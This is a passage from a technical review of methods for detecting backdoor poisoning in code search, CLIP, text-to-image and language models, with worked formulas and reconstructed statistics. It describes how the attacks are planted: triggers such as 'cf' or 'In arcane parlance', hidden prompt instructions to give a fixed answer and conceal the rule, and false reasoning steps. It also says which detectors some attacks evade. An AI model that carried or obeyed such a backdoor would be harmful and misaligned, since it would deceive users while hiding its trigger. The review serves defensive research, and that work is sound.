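To test whether MT4DP needs both follow-up queries, Chen and colleagues ran it on CodeBERT with one at a time. The synonym alone gave an average F1 of 16.74% and the mask alone 15.54%, compared with 27.32% for the two together. The synonym did better than the mask in six of the eight tests. Neither was useful alone, since flagging every query would give a higher F1 of 18.18%.

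The improvement probably comes from multiplying the two changes. Replacing "file" with "document" adds new associations, and masking it removes information, so either can move snippets for reasons unrelated to the backdoor. The product gives less weight to a snippet that moves for only one of the two queries. But both follow-up queries remove "file", so a function that legitimately matches this word may also move both times. Agreement between the queries therefore can't distinguish a planted link from an ordinary one.

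The team also varied the exponents on rank and similarity, which always add up to 1. The average F1 was highest with 0.7 for rank and 0.3 for similarity, but MT4DP still beat the baselines when it used either one alone. However, the team chose the exponents by measuring F1 on the same three attacks as in the main experiment. A defender who faces an unknown attack can't tune them this way, so the main results may be slightly too favourable.

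### Matching the query with the code

Chen and colleagues' main argument against the older methods is that a code search backdoor works only when the query contains the target word and a snippet contains the trigger, so detectors that examine only the code are incomplete. MT4DP's test is closer to how the attack works because it involves breaking the match between word and trigger and checking the result.

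Scanning code can still work despite this argument, because the trigger has to appear in many training snippets, where a detector can look for it without knowing the target word. KillBadCode does this, and in its own paper's tests it caught every poisoned sample in code search. Chen and colleagues did not compare MT4DP with KillBadCode.

Later evidence gives their argument some support. Li and colleagues designed an attack on code search that evaded activation clustering, spectral signatures and KillBadCode. They did not test MT4DP, so their results show a weakness in scanning code but not that changing the query would work better.

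Chen and colleagues list three limitations of their study. They tested only three search models and only Python code, although nothing in the method is specific to either. They could not compare MT4DP with CodeDetector, a method that looks for code tokens with an unusually large effect on a model's performance, because its developers had not released their code. They expect MT4DP to do better anyway, since CodeDetector also ignores the query. The paper is a preprint from July 2025, and there seems to be no later or published version.

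Yuan and colleagues tested CodeDetector on code search and other tasks, and found that it worked on simple triggers but not on those made of many tokens. In one example, they poisoned a clone detection model with a dead `if` statement as the trigger. The model's F1 was 98.22% on clean code and fell to zero when the code contained the whole statement. When they inserted the statement's tokens one at a time, F1 never fell below 97%. CodeDetector only flags a token that lowers performance by 30 percentage points, so it missed the trigger. It failed because it tested the tokens separately, when only the whole statement activated the backdoor. Ignoring the query played no part in this failure, because clone detection has no query.

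## Comparing the output with the request in image and language models

MT4DP can only compare one ranking with another, but in other systems a detector can compare the output directly with the request. If someone asks an image generator for a dog and gets a cat, the mistake is obvious without a second prompt. Clean models also make mistakes, though, so the detector still has to change something and see whether the mismatch behaves like a backdoor or an ordinary error.

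### Changing the descriptions of an image

CLIP, a widely used model of images and text, works much like neural code search, with one encoder for images and another for captions. To classify a photo, CLIP compares it with a sentence for each class, such as "a photo of a goldfish", and picks the closest. An attacker can add a trigger to some training images and replace their captions with the sentence for a target class, such as "banana". In one set of experiments, altering 1,500 of 500,000 pairs produced backdoors that typically worked at least 97% of the time.

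Niu, He and colleagues (2024) ran those experiments in *BDetCLIP*, which detects triggered images by changing the text instead of the image. They reason that a trigger is usually a simple pattern of pixels tied to the name of the target class, so the vector of a triggered image contains little information about what the class looks like. Its similarity to a description should therefore barely change when the description's meaning changes.

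GPT-4 writes two kinds of text for each class. For "goldfish", the first kind is five sentences about colour, body shape, fins, scales and swimming. The second is the standard sentence about a photo of a goldfish, followed by something irrelevant, such as "The bright sun cast shadows on the bustling city street." Niu and colleagues call these benign and malignant prompts. Let *v*(*x*) be the image's vector, $\bar{d}_j$ the average vector of the descriptions of class *j*, and *r<sub>j</sub>* the vector of the prompt with the irrelevant sentence. The score adds up the differences over all *C* classes, because the defender doesn't know the true one:

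$$\Omega(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{C}\Big[\cos\big(v(x),\bar{d}_j\big)-\cos\big(v(x),r_j\big)\Big]$$

BDetCLIP flags an image if Ω is below a threshold. The table below uses invented values for two classes. Each cell gives the image's similarity to the descriptions, then its similarity to the prompt with the irrelevant sentence.

| Image | Goldfish | Banana | Ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean photo of a goldfish | 0.30, 0.22 | 0.14, 0.10 | 0.12 |
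| Same photo with a trigger for "banana" | 0.13, 0.12 | 0.27, 0.25 | 0.03 |

The formula has a simpler form. CLIP scales its vectors to length 1, so each cosine is a dot product, and the sum collapses to

$$\Omega(x) = v(x)\cdot w, \qquad w=\sum_{j=1}^{C}\left(\frac{\bar{d}_j}{\|\bar{d}_j\|}-r_j\right)$$

The vector *w* is the same for every image, so the defender can compute it once. This helps explain why BDetCLIP checked 50,000 images in about three minutes, while TeCo, which corrupts each image in many ways, took more than ten hours. Using a fixed vector also makes BDetCLIP more similar to feature-based detection than its description suggests. Like spectral signatures, it scores each example along a single direction, but it gets that direction from the meaning of the texts rather than the spread of the data.

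The main tests used photographs from 1,000 classes, with a trigger in 30% of them. Two of the four attacks used a small patch, and the other two blended a pattern over the whole image. The table gives the average AUROC over the four attacks for each target class. SCALE-UP amplifies an image's pixel values and checks whether the label stays the same.

| Method | Ant | Banana | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
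| STRIP | 0.421 | 0.459 | 0.437 |
| SCALE-UP | 0.716 | 0.743 | 0.715 |
| TeCo | 0.945 | 0.890 | 0.881 |
| BDetCLIP | 0.964 | 0.946 | 0.975 |

TeCo did better than BDetCLIP in three of the 12 tests, all with blended patterns. STRIP's average score was worse than guessing because it scored between 0.11 and 0.27 on those same patterns.

Niu and colleagues set the threshold at the lowest score in a small set of clean images. With *n* such images, a new clean image has about a 1 in *n* + 1 chance of scoring below it. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so these results don't show how many triggered images the rule would miss.

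In the ablation, which removed one part of the method at a time, the irrelevant sentences mattered more than the descriptions. With "ant" as the target, replacing the descriptions with the standard class sentence lowered the average AUROC from 0.964 to 0.928, while removing the irrelevant sentences lowered it to 0.862. The irrelevant sentences also had to be short. Raising their limit from 10 words to 30 lowered the average from 0.950 to 0.862. Niu and colleagues explain that a long irrelevant text obscures the class name, so the similarities of triggered images fall too. The class name has to remain prominent because the attacker tied the trigger to it.

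BDetCLIP was much weaker against BadCLIP, an attack designed for this kind of model. Its AUROC was 0.694, below STRIP's 0.794. After a repair method fine-tuned the model, the attack still succeeded 90% of the time, but BDetCLIP's AUROC rose to 0.909.

Some CLIP backdoors hardly change the image's vector. In *CLIP-Inspector*, Jindal, Anand and colleagues (2026) consider a company that adapts CLIP for a customer without changing either encoder, by training a small extra network that generates part of the text prompt for each image. When the trigger is present, this network generates a prompt that shifts the text vectors in the attacker's favour. CLIP-Inspector tests the whole model before anyone uses it. For each class, it searches for a faint pattern that makes the model assign unrelated photos to that class, and it flags the model if it is far easier to push photos into one class than into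 the others. It judged 47 of 50 models correctly. Niu and colleagues adapted their test to one attack of this kind by adding the learned prompt to the irrelevant text, and reached an AUROC of 0.977.

### Why whole-image comparisons miss a swapped object

In an image generator, the text is the request and the image is the output. The obvious check is to encode both with CLIP and flag images that poorly match their prompts.

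*UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the images with each other. It appends random phrases such as "Iron Man" to the prompt, generates an image from each version, and computes the similarity of every pair of images. A clean model's images should vary with the added phrase, while a triggered model keeps producing what the attacker wants, so UFID flags prompts whose images are too alike. This applies STRIP's test to images. On the image generator Stable Diffusion, UFID's AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.96 across four attacks and two datasets.

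Both checks work when the attacker replaces the whole picture, but many attacks change only part of it. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the two similarities for several attacks. Each cell gives the average for clean prompts, then for triggered ones.

| Attack | What changes | Prompt and image | Images with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion | The whole picture | 0.292, 0.198 | 0.817, 0.945 |
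| BadT2I | A dog becomes a cat | 0.321, 0.305 | 0.748, 0.757 |
| BadT2I | An added patch | 0.321, 0.320 | 0.748, 0.767 |
| Rickrolling | The picture turns black and white | 0.320, 0.292 | 0.799, 0.806 |

If the prompt is "a dog sleeps on a bed near the window", a picture of a cat on that bed still matches most of it. A single score also reflects the bed, the window and the sleeping pose, so the wrong animal has little effect on it. UFID has the same problem. Adding "Iron Man" to the prompt changes most of the picture whether or not the backdoor is active, and the one object that stays the same adds only 0.009 to the average similarity.

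Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID performs less well when the attacker's images are as varied as clean ones. They also tested an attacker who knows the method and mixes clean images in with the target image during training. Detection became less accurate as the share of clean images grew, but the backdoor then stopped producing the target. However, this attack aimed at one fixed picture, which is the easiest case for UFID to detect. An attacker who only wants the model to produce cats when asked for dogs gets varied images without weakening the backdoor.

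### Listing what is missing and what has appeared

Li and colleagues look for individual objects that don't match the prompt and then check whether the mismatch persists. BlackMirror needs only the prompt and the images, and has four steps:

1. A language model lists the objects in the prompt. A vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures, lists the objects in the generated image several times, and BlackMirror keeps those that appear in at least half of the lists.
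2. Objects on both lists are safe. An object only in the prompt is missing, and an object only in the image is new. Both kinds are suspicious.
3. BlackMirror masks the prompt by deleting safe objects at random, and generates *N* new images from the shortened versions.
4. For each suspicious object, the vision-language model says whether it appears in each new image.

The third step is a content-changing test. The model drew the safe objects correctly, so the words for them are unlikely to be the trigger, and deleting those words should leave the backdoor active. This assumption could fail for attacks that add a patch or a style, because the trigger in such attacks might be the name of an object that the model draws correctly.

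The stability score uses the vision-language model's confidence instead of its bare answer. If ℓ<sub>yes</sub> and ℓ<sub>no</sub> are its raw scores for the two answers about object *o* in image *i*, then the probability that the object is present is

$$p_i(o)=\frac{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{yes}}}+e^{\ell_{\text{no}}}}$$

and the stability scores for new and missing objects are

$$s_{\text{new}}(o)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(o), \qquad s_{\text{missing}}(o)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-p_i(o)\big)$$

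BlackMirror flags the prompt if any suspicious object's score exceeds a threshold. Li and colleagues use five new images and a threshold of 0.999.

Suppose a user asks for "a dog with a red ball asleep on a sofa", and the prompt contains an invisible trigger character. The image shows a cat, a ball, a sofa and a lamp, so the ball and the sofa are safe, the dog is missing, and the cat and the lamp are new. The shortened prompts might be "a dog asleep on a sofa" and "a dog with a red ball asleep". The table gives invented probabilities that each suspicious object appears in the five new images.

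| Object | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Image 5 | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (new) | 0.9999 | 0.9998 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.9999 | 0.9998 |
| Lamp (new) | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.328 |
| Dog (missing) | 0.0002 | 0.0100 | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0010 | 0.9976 |

The cat's score is above 0.999, so BlackMirror flags the prompt. The lamp appeared in the first image by chance. The dog is absent from all five images, but its score stays below the threshold because of a 1% doubt about one image.

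A threshold this high requires near-certainty in every image. A backdoor that worked on 90% of prompts would show the cat in all five images only 59% of the time, so BlackMirror will probably miss many triggered prompts when a backdoor is unreliable.

BlackMirror runs two further checks on the same images, one for patches (regions that look pasted in) and one for artistic styles that the prompt doesn't mention. The defender therefore has to know which kinds of manipulation to look for, but doesn't need to know which one the attacker used.

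### How well the persistence check works

Li and colleagues tested eight attack settings on Stable Diffusion v1.5. A language model wrote 200 prompts for each pair of original and target content, and half of them received the trigger. The triggers included a zero-width space, an "ô" in place of an "o", and ordinary phrases such as "beautiful cat", which made the model draw a zebra. The table gives F1 scores and BlackMirror's false positive rate, all as percentages.

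| Attack | Plain text-image similarity | UFID | BlackMirror | BlackMirror's false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, object | 56.00 | 66.67 | 86.96 | 14.29 |
| EvilEdit, object | 73.68 | 60.87 | 85.71 | 10.34 |
| PaaS, object | 82.76 | 62.96 | 97.78 | 0.00 |
| Rickrolling, object | 82.76 | 94.59 | 98.04 | 4.00 |
| VillanDiffusion, whole picture | 75.76 | 90.91 | 80.00 | 28.12 |
| BadT2I, patch | 50.00 | 68.85 | 90.57 | 16.00 |
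| Rickrolling, style | 65.31 | 62.50 | 90.91 | 20.00 |
| BadT2I, style | 38.10 | 70.97 | 85.71 | 28.00 |
| Average | 65.55 | 72.29 | 89.46 | 15.09 |

When half the prompts are poisoned, flagging every prompt gives an F1 of about 67%. Plain similarity does no better than this on average, and UFID does only slightly better. UFID beats BlackMirror only on VillanDiffusion, which replaces the whole image.

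Most of BlackMirror's usefulness comes from the persistence check. When Li and colleagues left it out and flagged every prompt that produced a suspicious object, the average false positive rate was 93.06%, and in seven of the eight settings it was 100%. Generated pictures nearly always contain something that isn't in the prompt, such as a tree in the background. Checking whether the object persists reduced the average rate to 15.09%. Generating more images helped in some settings. For VillanDiffusion, the rate was 56.25% with one new image and 28.12% with five. The remaining false alarms may occur because a clean model can also add the same object every time, such as a collar on a dog.

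Li and colleagues write that false positive rates stayed below 5% on BadT2I and EvilEdit object replacement, but the rates in their results are 14.29% and 10.34%. The percentages also fit about 50 prompts per setting, not 200. For BadT2I, 4 false alarms among 28 clean prompts and 20 detections among 22 poisoned ones reproduce the reported rates. With so few clean prompts, one more false alarm raises the false positive rate by three or four percentage points. The split is probably uneven because the team counted a triggered prompt as clean if the backdoor failed to work on it. For object replacement, a vision-language model made that judgement by answering the same question that BlackMirror uses, so the detector and the labels may share some errors.

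In a second round with different targets, BlackMirror's average F1 was 88.49% and its false positive rate was 10.96%. But it detected only 52% of poisoned prompts when the attack turned motorbikes into bikes, probably because these two objects, and the words for them, are harder for the vision-language model to distinguish than a dog and a cat. Comparing the output with the request works only if the model can distinguish the two. A capable model is not enough on its own either, since asking the vision-language model directly, without the rest of the method, gave an average F1 of 69.32%.

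### Rewording the prompt

The meaning-preserving test also has a counterpart for image generators. In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) reword every prompt before the model receives it. They replace some words with synonyms, translate others ("white cat" becomes "white gato"), replace lookalike foreign letters with Latin ones, and add small spelling mistakes. The table shows how often three attacks succeeded on Stable Diffusion v1.4, with two triggers for each.

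| Attack | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| Textual Inversion | 100%, 100% | 0%, 0% |
| VillanDiffusion | 99%, 100% | 28%, 30% |

One Textual Inversion trigger was the phrase "beautiful car", which produced pictures of a chow chow dog. When the phrase was misspelled as "beautful car", the model generated a car again. Chew and colleagues found that the attack had moved the trigger's vector towards the dog and away from phrases with similar meanings, such as "beautiful automobile". The vectors for those synonyms had not moved, so replacing the trigger with one of them restored the intended meaning. This partly supports MT4DP's use of synonyms, though code search models learn their backdoors differently.

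Rewording a prompt can prevent harm, but it does not detect poisoning. A defender could use it for detection by generating one image from the original prompt and another from the reworded version, then comparing the objects in each, but Chew and colleagues did not test this. Their evidence that rewording leaves good images intact is indirect. They measured FID, which compares a collection of generated images with real ones, and found that it improved after rewording. FID does not use the prompts, so it can't show whether the reworded prompts still produced what users had asked for.

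### Checking an answer against the model's reasoning

Comparing a language model's answer with the question is harder, because checking the answer may require solving the problem. In *Chain-of-Scrutiny*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2024) have the suspect model solve it step by step. They assume that a backdoor is a shortcut from the trigger to the target output that bypasses reasoning, so the model's steps should still follow the question and contradict the planted answer.

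The method shows the model one worked example that restates a question, assesses each option and then concludes, and asks it to work through the user's question in the same way. It then compares this reasoning with the model's original answer and raises an alarm if the answer changes, the reasoning contradicts the original answer, or the reasoning mentions a trigger or special rule. In the experiments, GPT-4 made these comparisons.

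In one example, the question was what someone can estimate from an object's actual and apparent brightness, and it contained the trigger "cf". The model's reasoning was that comparing the two helps to estimate distance, which was option D, but it then chose option C, the object's size.

Li and colleagues planted these backdoors through the prompt, not through training data. They gave the model hidden instructions to answer C whenever "cf" appeared and not to reveal the rule, along with two examples. GPT-4 then chose C for every triggered multiple-choice question, and the other models did so 73% to 98% of the time. The table gives the percentage of triggered questions that Chain-of-Scrutiny caught, followed by its false positive rate.

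| Model | MMLU (exam questions) | CSQA (common sense) | ARC (school science) | AQuA (algebra) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 79, 28 | 85, 23 | 82, 9 | 73, 60 |
| GPT-4 | 86, 19 | 92, 16 | 95, 3 | 91, 57 |
| Gemini | 87, 26 | 72, 24 | 87, 6 | 81, 77 |
| Llama 3 | 80, 28 | 79, 15 | 87, 18 | 81, 64 |

Chain-of-Scrutiny needed its worked example. Without it, asking GPT-4 to explain its answers caught only 6% to 15% of triggered questions. On two text classification tasks, Chain-of-Scrutiny caught 85% to 91% with GPT-4 and 77% to 82% with Gemini.

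Chain-of-Scrutiny's main weakness is that it treats every change in the answer after reasoning as a sign of an attack. Reasoning often changes a clean model's answer too, usually for the better. On algebra questions with Gemini, the method flagged 81% of triggered questions and 77% of clean ones. Li and colleagues suggest looking only for contradictions between the reasoning and the final answer that follows it. This would miss triggered questions that the model gets right after reasoning, but those do no harm.

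Such a contradiction can also arise without a backdoor. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports that reasoning models under sustained pressure to accept a wrong option can give the wrong answer even when their reasoning supports the correct one. Regenerating the answer to match the reasoning did more harm than good on two sets of multiple-choice questions, partly because the reasoning contained both options.

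### When the attacker plants the reasoning too

Chain-of-Scrutiny can miss a backdoor that changes the reasoning along with the answer. Li and colleagues tested it against BadChain, an attack whose examples include a false reasoning step. The method caught 77% of triggered school mathematics problems with GPT-4o and 67% with Gemini. On a simpler task with letters, it caught 52% and 38%. False positive rates were at most 1%.

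Truong and Le (2026), in *Critical-CoT*, found that Chain-of-Scrutiny gave less protection on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Their attack adds a reasoning step that alters the correct answer. Across three sets of questions, the false step appeared in 87% to 90% of triggered responses without a defence and in 60% to 64% with Chain-of-Scrutiny. In one example, a boy has five toys and receives two from each parent, and the question ends with the trigger "In arcane parlance". The model correctly reaches nine, then multiplies by five because of the trigger and answers 45. When asked whether the reasoning contradicts the output, the model correctly finds no contradiction, because 45 follows from the added step.

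This example is a little unfair to Chain-of-Scrutiny. The model said it was following a special rule because of the phrase, which should raise an alarm under Li and colleagues' criteria, but Truong and Le asked only about contradictions. They also measured how often the false step survived, whereas Li and colleagues measured how often they detected the attack, so their figures are not directly comparable. But an attacker could write a false step that doesn't name the trigger, and the objection would then fully apply.

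BlackMirror compares the picture with the user's request, while Chain-of-Scrutiny compares two parts of the model's output, both of which a backdoor can corrupt. The question about toys gives no reason to multiply by five, so comparing each reasoning step with the question could expose the attack. This comparison would need a second model that the attacker has not compromised, because the suspect model already follows the attacker's rule.

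Truong and Le trained the model itself to recognise suspicious phrases and reasoning steps. After this training, the false step appeared in under 1% of triggered responses, and the model wrongly flagged about 1% of clean questions. They did not test triggers based on a topic or meaning.

These results don't show how well Chain-of-Scrutiny handles poisoned training data. Li and colleagues expect it to work in principle, but they left the question open because the smaller models they could have poisoned might not reason well enough. That obstacle has largely gone, because GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-14B are both capable of multi-step reasoning, and Truong and Le fine-tuned backdoors into them. The false step appeared in 98% to 99% of triggered responses. However, their comparison with Chain-of-Scrutiny appears to cover only backdoors planted through the prompt.

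## How many of the alarms are false

A clean search model also reorders its results when the wording of a query changes, so MT4DP's alarms are useful only if a backdoor causes noticeably more reordering than this.

In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues trained one clean model and one with the dead-code backdoor. They gave both models 100 queries containing the target word, then the same queries with a synonym in its place. Both models ranked a collection of 1,719 snippets, 100 of which contained the trigger. Snippets in the top 50 moved an average of 100.8 places in the poisoned model and 86.9 in the clean one.

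The clean model produced 86% as much movement as the poisoned one. The experiment used one model of each kind and gave no figure for the spread between queries, so it can't show whether a second clean model would also have reached 100. The finished method also uses a different measure, in which no snippet can move more than 49 places.

### How far clean models move

Studies of ordinary search engines suggest that this much movement is normal in a clean model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval Pipelines with Query Variation Generators* (Penha, Câmara and Hauff, 2021) tested seven ranking models on queries altered without changing their meaning. The quality of the top ten results fell by about 20% on average. Part of the loss came from the first search missing relevant documents. When only the reordering step used the altered query, quality fell by 9%. MT4DP also reorders a list that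 the original query produced, which should spare it some false alarms.

More recent models have the same weakness. *Out of Style* (Cao, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) rewrote questions to be less formal, less readable or more polite, or to contain errors. Two neural search models then found about 15% fewer of the passages containing the answer, and 40% fewer in the worst case. Most of this drop was not due to rewrites that changed the answer, because human checkers judged that about 95% of a sample of rewritten questions still had the same answer.

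These studies measure the quality of results, but a ranking can change a great deal without getting better or worse. In *Hybrid Retrieval for COVID-19 Literature* (2026), the quality of neural search fell by 11.6% when queries became conversational and rose by 3.0% when they became lists of keywords. MT4DP would count both as changes in the ranking.

Larger models may be less sensitive to small changes in their input. *When Claims Evolve* (2025) tested how well models match misinformation to existing fact-checks. Typing errors lowered a small model's retrieval score by 8 to 14 points, but that of the much larger SFR-Embedding-Mistral by less than one point. CodeBERT and CodeT5 are small by current standards, so MT4DP might raise fewer false alarms on a newer model, though Chen and colleagues did not test one.

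A good code search model should be sensitive to some of the words that MT4DP replaces. *NS3* (2022) tested code search models by replacing the data that a query refers to with data from another query, on the expectation that a good model would then give the original code a lower score. "File", "list", "string" and "object" are all on MT4DP's list of suspects, but they often name the data that a function works on, so masking them removes information that a clean model ought to use.

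Synonyms keep more of the meaning, but automatic replacements are often wrong. Penha and colleagues found that fewer than 38% of replacements from WordNet, a lexical database, produced a valid rewording. One turned "what is dark energy" into "what is blackness energy". Replacing a word with the one whose vector is nearest, which is closer to what MT4DP does, worked about 62% of the time. MT4DP needs only ten replacements, so a person could check each one, but the same replacement can suit one query and not another. For example, "document" can replace "file" in "read a file", but not in "close a file descriptor".

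Repeating the test doesn't remove this kind of error. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025), the full study behind the 560,000 tests described earlier, found that faulty changes to the input were the most common cause of false alarms. When the team ran the failed tests ten times, 46% of these false alarms recurred every time, compared with 21% of the real faults. The filter in *Explanation-Guided Metamorphic Testing of Specialized Language Models* (2026) might help. It keeps a changed text only if a language model judges that the original and the changed text imply each other.

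Even a perfect synonym would leave the problem of legitimate dependence. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, face it in UNMASK, a detector for language models that fill in many masked words at once. UNMASK masks each word of a prompt in turn and measures how much the predicted answer changes. Wang and colleagues note that this influence alone can't distinguish a trigger from a content word that the answer properly depends on. They therefore multiply it by a measure of how poorly the word fits its context:

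$$\text{suspicion}(w) = \text{influence}(w) \times \frac{m(w)}{m(w)+c(w)}$$

*c*(*w*) is the probability the model assigns to the word given the rest of the prompt, and *m*(*w*) is the probability it assigns when the whole prompt is masked. Suppose two words both have an influence of 4 and an *m* of 0.001. If the context makes the first likely, with a *c* of 0.2, and the second unlikely, with a *c* of 0.0001, their suspicions are 0.02 and 3.6.

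UNMASK detected 99.3% of prompts containing a trigger at a false positive rate of 5%. The same correction would help MT4DP little, because the target word in code search is an ordinary word that fits the user's query. For example, "file" fits the query "read a file into a string" whether or not the model has been poisoned.

### Rebuilding the counts

Chen and colleagues report precision, accuracy and F1 but not the false positive rate. Their scores and the make-up of their test set, 100 poisoned queries and 900 clean ones, are enough to calculate it. For fixed dead code with "file" as the target word on CodeBERT, the scores correspond to these counts:

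| | Flagged as poisoned | Passed as clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned queries | 57 | 43 | 100 |
| Clean queries | 241 | 659 | 900 |

The counts match the published precision (19.13%), accuracy (71.60%) and F1 (28.64%) exactly. MT4DP caught 57% of the poisoned queries and flagged 26.8% of the clean ones, so a poisoned query was 2.1 times as likely to raise an alarm as a clean one. This difference is well beyond chance for samples of this size, but an alarm is a weak signal for judging a single query.

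Precision would be lower still if poisoned queries were rarer than one in ten. If π is their share, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)f}$$

If one query in a hundred is poisoned, about 2% of the alarms are correct (0.0057 / (0.0057 + 0.2651)). That is more than 46 false alarms for each correct one. For half the alarms to be correct at the same recall, MT4DP would need a false positive rate of about 0.6%.

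A share of 1% is not pessimistic. "File" accounts for roughly a tenth of all occurrences of the ten suspected words, so about one in ten of the queries that MT4DP tests would contain it. If one model in ten had this backdoor, the share would be 1%. The calculation assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay the same, although MT4DP's threshold would shift somewhat with the mix of queries. Good detectors also raise many false alarms when poisoning is rare. With UNMASK's rates, about one alarm in six would be correct at a share of 1%.

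The same method recovers the counts for all 24 of MT4DP's tests as whole numbers of queries, which is a good sign that the published scores are sound. The exceptions are two apparent misprints on CodeT5, the precision of 16.80% mentioned earlier and an accuracy of 65.80% that should probably be 68.50%. The table gives averages over the eight tests on each model, calculated from the published scores.

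| Model | Poisoned queries flagged | Clean queries flagged | Ratio | Precision if 1% are poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 46.4% | 21.6% | 2.1 | 2.1% |
| CodeT5 | 41.6% | 27.4% | 1.5 | 1.5% |
| BiRNN | 64.4% | 17.8% | 3.6 | 3.5% |

The results vary widely within each model. In the BadCode test on BiRNN with "data" as the target word, MT4DP flagged 19% of the poisoned queries and 20% of the clean ones, so its alarms did not help tell the two apart. In the other three tests with that model and target word, it flagged between 72% and 83% of the poisoned queries.

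### Flagging every query

An F1 score of 27% is hard to interpret without something to compare it with. A detector that flagged all 1,000 queries would catch every poisoned one and have a precision of 10%, so its F1 would be

$$\frac{2 \times 0.1 \times 1}{0.1 + 1} = 18.2\%$$

A detector that flags everything is useless, so any worthwhile method should beat its score of 18.2%. MT4DP's average is well above that on CodeBERT and BiRNN. On CodeT5, its scores range from 17.4% to 29.5% and average 21.4%, only about three points higher than flagging everything. Four of its 24 scores are below 18.2%, two on CodeT5 and one each on CodeBERT and BiRNN.

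F1 puts MT4DP at some disadvantage here because, when poisoned items are scarce, it rewards a detector for flagging more. On CodeT5, MT4DP flagged about 29% of the queries. Flagging that many at random would give an F1 of about 15%, so MT4DP did better than chance.

The older methods do worse. Their highest F1 on any model is ONION's 12.98%, below the 18.2% that flagging every snippet would give. If the poisoned share of snippets was really about 5.8%, as ONION's scores suggest, flagging every snippet would give only 11.0%. ONION beats that in two of its eight tests, and the other two methods never do. MT4DP's large percentage gains are therefore over detectors that did worse than flagging everything in most or all of their tests.

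### A threshold that always finds something

MT4DP flagged between 20% and 31% of all queries in each of the 24 tests because its threshold is the average score. This share depends on the shape of the score distribution, not the size of the scores. If a clean model's rankings moved half as much, every score and the average would fall together, and MT4DP would flag the same queries. If every query had the same score, it would flag them all.

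A developer who took any alarm as a sign of poisoning would therefore reject every clean model. STRIP and UNMASK set their thresholds on clean inputs, which at least lets the defender choose the false positive rate (5% for UNMASK).

### Queries compared with snippets

MT4DP flags queries while the older methods flag snippets, so their false alarm rates can't be compared directly, even when the same share of queries and snippets is poisoned. Each query returns 50 snippets, so even a small error rate on snippets affects many queries. If false alarms on snippets were independent, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.5% of them would raise at least one false alarm on 22% of queries, about the same as MT4DP's rate on CodeBERT. At ONION's rate of about 43%, almost every query would have a false alarm.

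Converting to queries would therefore make ONION look even worse, but a good snippet detector could look better, because a developer can drop one suspicious snippet and still show the other 49. An alarm about a query casts doubt on the whole list. A fair test would give every method the same task, such as keeping triggered snippets out of the top ten while losing as few clean ones as possible.

Some of the published baseline scores also can't be right. For fixed dead code with "file" on CodeT5, spectral signatures has a published accuracy of 97.53% and a precision of 4.00%. If 10% of the snippets were poisoned, that accuracy would mean errors on only 2.47% of all snippets. Even if every error were a false alarm, precision would be 10 / 12.47, or 80%. With 5.8% poisoned, it would still be at least 70%. The published scores fit a poisoned share of about 1%.

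The scores for BadCode with "data" on CodeT5 (97.65% and 4.17%) also imply that about 1% of the snippets were poisoned. The scores for spectral signatures with fixed dead code and "file" imply 21% on CodeBERT and about 4% on BiRNN, though the test set should have been the same each time. In another CodeT5 test, the method has the same precision and F1 as in the first example but an accuracy of 67.53%, so one of the two accuracies may be a misprint. These errors don't affect MT4DP's own scores, but they make its margin over spectral signatures unreliable.

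### Counting alarms by word

The best reply to these criticisms is that nobody has to act on a single alarm. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that one query's result can't identify the target word, so they add up the alarms for each suspected word. They give one example, for BadCode on CodeBERT with "file" as the target word. The table shows how many of each word's 100 queries MT4DP flagged.

| given | param | value | data | return | list | function | object | string | file |
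|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 14 | 21 | 22 | 29 | 31 | 35 | 37 | 63 |

"File" leads by 26 alarms, a much clearer result than any single query could give. Pooling helps, as BlackMirror's persistence check does, because an accidental mismatch is less likely to recur than a planted one. A developer who investigated only the leading word would have found the right one, even though three-quarters of the 257 alarms were false.

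MT4DP falsely flagged more than a third of the queries chosen for the clean words "string" and "object", which carry much of a query's meaning. Replacing "given" or "param", which are also clean but add little to a query, hardly ever raised an alarm. The test evidently responds to how much a word matters as well as to whether someone has poisoned it.

Some of the 63 alarms for "file" would probably have occurred in a clean model, because that word also matters to a query. The published results don't show how many, but they allow a rough comparison for "data", which had 21 alarms when "file" was the target word. The published scores imply 42 in the separate model where BadCode targeted "data". The backdoor appears to have doubled the number of alarms for that word, which is the strongest evidence in the paper that MT4DP detects poisoning and not only important words.

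But if the backdoor also added about 21 alarms for "file", a clean model would have raised 42, and "file" would still have ranked first. The figures are too inconsistent to settle this. The main results for the same attack imply 52 alarms for "file" and 167 for the other words, whereas the counts by word give 63 and 194.

Some word always ranks first, so a developer needs to know how large a lead is suspicious. In the example, the highest clean word had 1.7 times the average for clean words. If that ratio held in the other tests, the target word would have to exceed it to rank first. By this rough rule, the target word would rank first in seven of the eight tests on CodeBERT, seven on BiRNN, but only one on CodeT5. Pooling makes a moderate signal much easier to see, but on CodeT5 the signal may be smaller than the ordinary differences between words.

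### The missing control

In every test, all the poisoned queries were chosen for one word and all the clean ones for nine others, so the results can't separate the effect of the backdoor from the effect of the word. Running the same 1,000 queries through clean models would separate the two, because each query could then serve as its own control.

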